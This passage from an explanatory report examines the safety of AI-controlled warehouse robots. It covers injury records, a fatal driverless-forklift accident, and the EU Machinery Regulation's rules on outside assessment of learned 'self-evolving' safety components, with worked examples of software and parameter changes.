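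The Ohio claims are mostly for contact injuries, while the increase at Amazon is mostly in strains. One reason for the difference is that the Ohio claims come mainly from factories, with only four from transport, warehousing and utilities combined. Ohio's database also leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

Suresh and colleagues searched for robot-related words in injury descriptions one to three sentences long, which can miss injuries that robots contribute to indirectly. If a robot crushes a worker's hand, the worker will mention the robot, but a picker with a sore wrist may write only "repetitive reaching". Burtch and colleagues compared whole warehouses, which captures such injuries whether or not anyone attributes them to robots.

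### A death after a stop that worked

In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company in Washington state. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a report by the state's investigators of workplace deaths, gives this preliminary account:

1. A strip of plastic wrapping caught on the forklift's raised forks and hung in the field of its safety sensor.
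2. The forklift stopped and sounded an alarm.
3. The coordinator went to remove the plastic without pressing the emergency stop. He probably bent or knelt under the forks, where the sensor could not detect him.
4. He pulled the plastic away, and the forklift restarted automatically because its sensor field was clear.
5. The forks came down and crushed him against the cover of a wheel.

A colleague found him slumped over the forklift. It began to move again, and the colleague pressed the emergency stop.

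The protective stop had worked, so a scanner with a higher performance level would not have saved him. The forklift lacked a safety function that prevents a restart while somebody is within reach of the forks. It could have required a manual reset after every stop, or a sensor could have monitored the space under the forks.

The manufacturer instead relied on instructions. In its manual, it told workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would have required a manual reset, and it used a sticker to warn them not to work under raised forks. Strips of plastic often set off the alarm, so workers cleared them routinely, and someone was likely to skip a step eventually. According to the Washington State FACE Program, the company trained its staff after the death to use the emergency stop and to remove the plastic with a long-handled tool, which keeps them out from under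 the forks if they use it.

This accident also weakens the case for letting some robots restart by themselves to save staff time. Automatic restarts are reasonable for a low robot whose scanners cover all the space it can move into, but this forklift could move its forks into space that its sensor did not cover.

### Recent lawsuits

In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, sued the company. He alleged that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit concerns his warning and dismissal, and doesn't provide an injury rate for humanoid robots.

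In the other case, a technician is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker FANUC, alleging that a conventional industrial arm struck him in 2023 while he was helping to take it apart. If his account is right, the accident resembles the maintenance deaths that Layne found and has little to do with AI.

### What the records leave out

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. NIOSH researchers counted 61 between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne later confirmed 20 fewer over a longer period. The census had no separate code for robots, so the count depends on the search words and the definition of a robot. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns a case from February 2024 in which a robot arm crushed a worker's chest, but also one in which a worker died of natural causes.

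The descriptions often omit the safeguards too. Reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage in 55 percent of the Ohio claims, or whether its power was on in a third of them. Records like these rarely include the performance level of a safety function, whether anyone had certified the installation, which software directed the robot or how many hours it had run. Investigators therefore cannot use them to compare certified with uncertified installations, or AI coordinators with conventional fleet software.

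Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed. Robots probably became more common over that time, in which case claims per robot fell even further. However, the researchers lacked the employee numbers they needed to calculate rates, and claims of all kinds may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the standards.

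A better study would record each robot's working hours, the hours people spent within its reach, its certified safety functions, its software version and every injury, including strains. Much of this information already exists. For example, an operator could link the stops recorded in its robots' VDA 5050 state messages to its injury log. Suresh and colleagues also suggest adding the model number to injury reports, which would let investigators look up the robot's certificates.

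To test whether a certified design reduces injuries, an operator with many warehouses could upgrade them to it in random order and compare injury rates at the upgraded warehouses with rates at those not yet upgraded. Simply comparing certified sites with uncertified ones would not be enough, because companies that pay for certification may also train people better.

A trial of whether certification reduces injuries would have to be large. Suppose that robots hit or crush one worker in 1,000 each year and that certification halves this rate. The trial would need about 47,000 worker-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A company of Amazon's size could supply them, but a typical warehouse operator has too few workers. Deaths are too rare for this kind of comparison. Strain injuries are common enough that a much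 smaller trial could test how a slower pace or a new coordinator affects them.

### What this means for where AI belongs

The maintenance deaths support the case for keeping AI outside the safety functions. A lock on the power switch would have prevented many of them, and it works whatever software directs the robot. The forklift death is evidence that a trusted layer must control restarts as well as stops.

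No injury data yet show that learned detectors prevent more harm than simpler measures such as a manual reset or an ordinary distance sensor. Either of those measures could have protected the coordinator. A system able to recognise a person under the forks might also have kept the forklift from restarting, which supports the case for certified AI detection. Sanders and colleagues also favour better perception, calling for sensors that detect hands and feet.

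The Amazon comparisons provide the most support for assessing the whole system. If robots bring more strains because people work faster, an assessor who examines only scanners and brakes will miss the main way the installation hurts people. A safety case could limit the pace at each station and set a maximum rate of strain injuries, which are frequent enough to measure. The operator would then have to slow the coordinator down if injuries exceeded that rate, even if every protective stop had worked.

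## Who must approve an AI-controlled machine, and when again?

In Europe, most warehouse robots need no outside approval. The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration that the robot meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE mark. An integrator who combines robots, arms and software into an installation that works as one unit does the same, because European law counts the installation as a machine. An outside body must assess a few kinds of product, including some that use AI.

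### From the Directive to the Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the new law, gives 14 January, but the EU corrected the date a few days later. Certificates that outside bodies issued under the Directive remain valid until they expire.

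Standards are voluntary under both laws, but if the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 this status on 7 September 2026. It also lists the new ISO 13855. According to IBF Solutions, a copyright dispute had put the listing of the robot standards in doubt.

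The same decision repeals the list on 20 January 2027, so the standards will keep this status for only four and a half months unless the Commission lists them again under the Regulation. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported on 21 October that the Commission expected to publish its first new list before the end of 2026 and to include the vast majority of the current standards.

Some standards will carry over only in part. The European standards bodies have been comparing about 670 standards with the Regulation's new requirements, and the Commission will add a restriction wherever it finds a gap. Its examples of possible restrictions concern the reliability of control systems and "protection against corruption", which means protecting software and data from accidental or deliberate changes. Both matter for a robot that receives commands over a network. Another standard, EN 50742,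 is meant to fill the gap on protection against corruption.

ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, may need changes too. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France argued that the standard's draft revision conflicts with the Regulation. The draft would accept other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, whereas France reads the Regulation as requiring physical barriers. The group agreed that the draft needs improvement. The outcome could affect whether robots can operate without fences.

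### Who assesses what

The Regulation sorts products by who must assess them. The outside bodies, which national authorities appoint, are called notified bodies.

| Product | Place in the Regulation | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot or arm with conventional safety functions | Not listed | The manufacturer |
| Safety scanner, light curtain or safety controller sold separately | Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer, if it follows listed standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
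| Safety component or built-in system with "self-evolving behaviour" | Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body |

A gap in the standards therefore affects a scanner more than a robot. If no listed standard covers protection against corruption, the robot's manufacturer has to show compliance another way but may still do the assessment itself, while the scanner's manufacturer has to go to a notified body. A company that already has a certificate under the Directive can get a supplementary one that covers only cybersecurity, AI or both.

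A notified body can assess a machine in three ways. It can examine the design and a sample and issue a certificate that lasts at most five years, after which the manufacturer ensures that later units match the sample. It can instead approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine one finished unit, which suits a one-off installation.

Part A has six categories:

- detachable drive shafts, such as those between a tractor and the machine it powers
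- guards for those shafts
- lifts for servicing vehicles
- portable cartridge-operated tools, such as some nail guns
- safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving"
- machinery with built-in systems of this kind that nobody has sold separately

For the last category, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) confirm that the notified body assesses only the learned system, not the rest of the machine. A notified body could therefore approve a person detector without checking whether the robot's brakes are strong enough or whether racks block the camera.

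The Regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include the interactions between machines that work as one unit, and safety-related controls must apply coherently to the whole unit. The law therefore supports engineers who want to assess the complete installation, but it normally leaves that assessment to the integrator, without an independent assessor.

### What "self-evolving" means

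The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Developers normally train a model, freeze it and then install it, so the model does not change in use. If the term covers only models that keep learning in use, most learned safety components fall outside Part A.

Pierrick Balaire, a director at the testing company Intertek, argues for the wider meaning in Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025). In his view, a frozen model still counts because its behaviour was learned, which makes it hard to predict. Intertek sells AI testing and help with the Regulation, so it would gain customers if regulators agreed.

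The wider meaning also fits the purpose of Part A. Reasons for putting a dangerous product there include a lack of listed standards covering it and uncertain methods for assessing its risks, and both apply to a frozen person detector. The narrower meaning would leave the two machine-learning categories almost empty, because TR 5469 describes no acceptable way for AI that can affect a safety function to keep learning in use. Lawmakers are unlikely to have written two categories for products that hardly anyone would build.

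The Regulation's wording, however, suggests a machine that changes after it is sold. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise during the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, and the Regulation refers to a machine's "learning phase". The Commission's 2021 proposal defined "artificial intelligence system", as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* shows, but the final law does not. Lawmakers may have wanted something narrower than AI in general, or they may have wanted to avoid depending on an AI law that was still under negotiation.

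The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but its editors have not agreed on the chapter about AI in safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group had approved only four other chapters by 5 November 2026. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so a court could interpret the Regulation differently.

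### The two readings applied

The dispute does not affect every product. The table assumes that the models are frozen.

| | Only models that go on learning count | Every trained model counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordinator, with conventional scanners and brakes protecting people | No notified body | No notified body |
| Person detector sold as a separate component | Notified body, until listed standards cover learned detection | Notified body |
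| Person detector that a robot maker builds into its own robot | The robot maker may assess it alone | Notified body, for the detector only |

The AI coordinator does not need assessment by a notified body under either reading because it does not ensure a safety function. That would change if its map were the only thing keeping robots away from a technician.

For now, the separate detector needs a notified body either way. It falls under Part B because it detects people, and its maker can avoid a notified body only by following listed standards that cover everything relevant. The Commission asked the standards bodies for standards on self-evolving machinery by January 2026, but they did not finish all the priority work on time.

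The outcome therefore depends on the definition mainly when a robot maker develops its own detector. Agility Robotics' Digit 5, which is to use AI to detect people, could be such a case if the company sells it in Europe. The wider reading avoids the odd result that a detector needs outside assessment if a supplier sells it but not if the robot maker builds it in. A careful manufacturer should plan for assessment by a notified body, since wrongly assuming it doesn't need one could force it to withdraw robots already on sale.

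The definition also affects which other rules apply to the AI coordinator. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. These rules are not limited to safety functions, so on the wider reading of the definition they could apply to a coordinator that needs no notified body. Autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function, according to CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024).

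### Why machinery left most of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of rules for learned safety components in machines. It treats these components as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of these duties for machinery before they applied.

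The Omnibus did this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. Lawmakers were concerned that applying both laws together "might lead to overlaps", as quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act.

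The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. Guidance from the notified bodies supports this. In 2025 they agreed that a body approved for machinery could also check the AI Act's requirements without full approval under that Act. But manufacturers would still have had to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules.

The ETUC also objects to a two-year gap in which no AI-specific law covers machines. This is partly right, but the Omnibus would have delayed the duties anyway. According to the law firm Cooley, they were to apply to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them by a year. Compared with the original law, workers therefore lose one year of protection if the Commission meets its deadline and the new rules apply at once. They lose more if the Commission is late or weakens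 the requirements. Meanwhile, the Machinery Regulation's own rule on outside assessment begins in January 2027.

The ETUC gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a person and leaves no record of why. Under the Machinery Regulation, if the AI counts as self-evolving, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the data is recorded only so that authorities can check compliance, and the Regulation does not give the driver or a safety representative access to it.

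Another worry is that the Omnibus narrows the AI Act's definition of a "safety component". The definition now depends on the provider's stated purpose and excludes systems meant solely to assist users or optimise performance. A detector intended to brake a forklift before a collision would still count, but a supplier might sell the same detector as driver assistance. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition, so the change does not directly decide who must assess a machine, but it could influence the requirements that the Commission writes by 2028.

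EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *AI Omnibus deal* that machinery law was not designed for AI that affects people's pace of work, tasks, monitoring or ability to challenge decisions. This is too pessimistic about pace. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to reduce fatigue and physical stress as far as possible, taking into account the principle of "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". An authority could apply that to a coordinator that delivers shelves faster than a picker can safely empty them.

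EDRi's argument is stronger on monitoring and the right to challenge decisions, which the Machinery Regulation does not address. The AI Act may still cover these through its separate high-risk category for employment, whose duties begin on 2 December 2027. A coordinator that assigned work to people based on their individual performance could fall into that category.

### The United States and China

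American law puts more of the burden on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA enforces this duty but does not approve robots before they are sold, and it has no standard specifically for them. Its general rules on machine guarding, lockout and forklifts apply instead.

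The R15.06 and R15.08 robot standards are voluntary, but after an accident OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that employers knew about a hazard and that a practical remedy existed. A buyer can also make a standard binding by writing it into the purchase contract.

OSHA requires most electrical equipment in workplaces to be approved, normally by a nationally recognised testing laboratory. Each laboratory tests against particular product standards, so a buyer has to check whether those standards cover working close to people. The approval that Agility reports for Digit on a customer's production line does not show whether they do.

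The American system can address a hazard that no product law lists, because the employer's duty covers the whole workplace and continues after every update. But nobody has to check a learned detector before people start relying on it, and a small warehouse operator is much less able than the manufacturer to judge the detector.

China is still drafting its standards for humanoid robots. Under Chinese law, companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory national standard, but recommended standards are generally voluntary. How strictly China controls humanoids will therefore depend on which of the planned safety standards become mandatory.

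The EU has no separate category for humanoids, so a manufacturer could assess one without an outside body if its safety functions were conventional. But the Machinery Regulation requires a machine's normal stop to end by cutting power to the motors, which would make a standing humanoid fall. It also allows an "operational stop" with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A manufacturer would have to show that its balancing software does this reliably, or make the robot kneel before the power goes off.

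### When a change requires a new assessment

Any of these approvals applies to the machine as somebody assessed it. The European Union requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and a physical or digital change counts as one only if all of these are true:

- It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
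- The risk makes it necessary either to add guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or to take extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

A company that makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer of the affected machine. It has to assess the risks, prepare the documents, sign the declaration and, for a Part A product, go to a notified body. If the change affects only one machine in an installation, these duties cover only that machine.

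The second condition lets a manufacturer plan for updates. An integrator can state in the original risk assessment that the operator will replace the coordinator every month. The integrator can also define what a new version may do and test the safety functions against the worst commands it could give. An update within those limits is then not a substantial modification.

The last condition leaves a gap. Suppose an update lets the coordinator route a crane's load over a walkway. This is a new and serious hazard, but if the operator can remove it with a rule in the ordinary planning software, the safety control system stays the same and the change is not substantial. A separate EU directive on work equipment still requires the operator, as an employer, to keep the crane safe for workers and to have it inspected after modifications that could make it dangerous.

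According to ANSI (2026), the American standard R15.08-3 also covers changes to the robots' surroundings, so moving a rack counts as a change even if nobody has touched a robot. The table compares the two approaches for four common changes. The last column lists sensible checks for a review under R15.08-3.

| Change | When it could be a substantial modification in the EU | What the operator should check |
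|---|---|---|
| New AI model | Its behaviour makes a new safety device necessary | Commands it can send and limits that the safety controller enforces |
| New map | Robots enter an area that needs a gate switch to stop them | Floor, clearances and blind corners in the new area |
| New tool | A sharper gripper needs a light curtain, or a heavier one needs a stronger base | Stopping times, contact forces and dropped loads |
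| New layout | Moved racks make extra scanners necessary | Escape routes and what the existing scanners can see |

### Case 1: a route-planning update

In the example warehouse, a new version of the coordinator finds a faster route, and robots now pass a packing bench once a minute instead of once an hour. The integrator had assumed frequent exposure everywhere, so the existing safety functions are good enough and the update is not a substantial modification. The operator should still record the version, repeat the tests in which the coordinator gives dangerous commands, and watch whether robots begin to block exits.

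The answer could be different if the integrator had assumed one pass an hour. If the integrator had used the risk graph to choose the level, the more frequent exposure could raise the required level from PL d to PL e and make the existing scanner inadequate. Adding better detection would mean changing the safety control system, so the operator would probably become the manufacturer of the modified robots.

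### Case 2: a new vision-language-action model

The operator now replaces the picking arms' program with a vision-language-action model. The fence and light curtain still keep people away from the arms. If a check is valid whichever AI controls the arms, the technical argument for the stop would still hold, but the check may not cover other hazards.

One of these is a thrown object. Suppose the old program never moved goods faster than 1.5 metres per second, while the new model sometimes reaches 3. An item that slips from the gripper 1.5 metres above the floor takes about 0.55 seconds to land. It travels 0.83 metres at the old speed and lands inside the light curtain, which is 0.93 metres from the arms' reach. At the new speed it travels 1.66 metres and can hit somebody outside, because the curtain does not stop flying objects.

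If the integrator originally assessed the arms at full speed, the operator has nothing new to protect against. Otherwise, whether the change is substantial depends on the protection the operator adds. A fixed panel that does not alter the safety control system would not make the change substantial, but a shutter that has to signal the safety controller when it opens probably would.

The model may also accept any written instruction. If regulators consider it self-evolving, the operator or supplier must show that the model keeps the arms within their defined task. A safety controller can enforce a boundary in space, but it cannot detect whether an arm is packing a bottle or pouring it out. If the operator also wanted the model to control when the arms stop for people, the model would be ensuring a safety function, and on the wider reading a notified body would have to assess it.

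### Case 3: a changed safety parameter

A supervisor is annoyed by needless stops and has a technician shorten the mobile robots' protective field from 2 metres to 1.5. The change takes a minute and involves no AI. A fully loaded robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.30 metres before its brakes act, which leaves 1.20 metres for braking. At 0.8 metres per second squared, its speed when it reaches a person standing still is

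√(1.5² − 2 × 0.8 × 1.20) = √0.33 ≈ 0.57 m/s

The robot would hit the person at more than a third of its original speed, although the scanner, controller and brakes all worked.

This is the most dangerous of the three changes, yet it may not be a substantial modification, because the remedy is to restore the old value, which requires no new protective device. A separate provision of the Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent changes to settings that could lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. But if the technician has the password, the employer must make sure nobody uses it without a review.

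A review might find a safe way to shorten the field. If the safety controller limits the robots to 1.2 metres per second, the loaded stopping distance falls to 0.24 + 0.90 = 1.14 metres. A field of 1.5 metres then leaves 0.36 metres for scanner error and brake wear, slightly more than the original 0.29. The operator would need to measure the new stopping distances and record the new checksum before the robots returned to service.

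### What would settle who should check

The quickest way to reduce the uncertainty about self-evolving behaviour would be for the Commission to state in its guide whether frozen models count as self-evolving. Only lawmakers or the courts could make a binding decision. Neither the guide nor a binding decision would show whether outside assessment makes machines safer.

A blind test could show whether learned person detectors approved by notified bodies fail less often than those assessed only by their manufacturers. Market surveillance authorities could collect products of both kinds and test them all with the same unseen scenes of people crouching, lying down or wearing unusual clothing. If 40 percent of the self-assessed products failed and only 10 percent of the others did, about 30 products in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a smaller difference would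 require far more products than are likely to exist soon. Authorities would also have to allow for the possibility that better manufacturers choose outside assessment.

Accident records could help determine which products belong in Part A. The European Commission has hired a contractor to analyse accidents involving high-risk machinery, but national data are inconsistent and contain few details, according to the Commission's meeting minutes. Stakeholders at the meeting wanted the analysis to establish whether the machine itself was at fault, and the member states agreed. For AI-controlled machines, investigators would also need the software version, the safety settings and any recent changes.

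Two of the main reasons for keeping learned detectors in Part A will disappear once listed standards cover them and engineers agree on how to assess their risks. The law would then allow the Commission to move them to Part B, where a manufacturer that follows the standards may assess its own product. If hidden tests or accidents showed that manufacturers often applied those standards wrongly, the Commission would have grounds to keep outside assessment compulsory.
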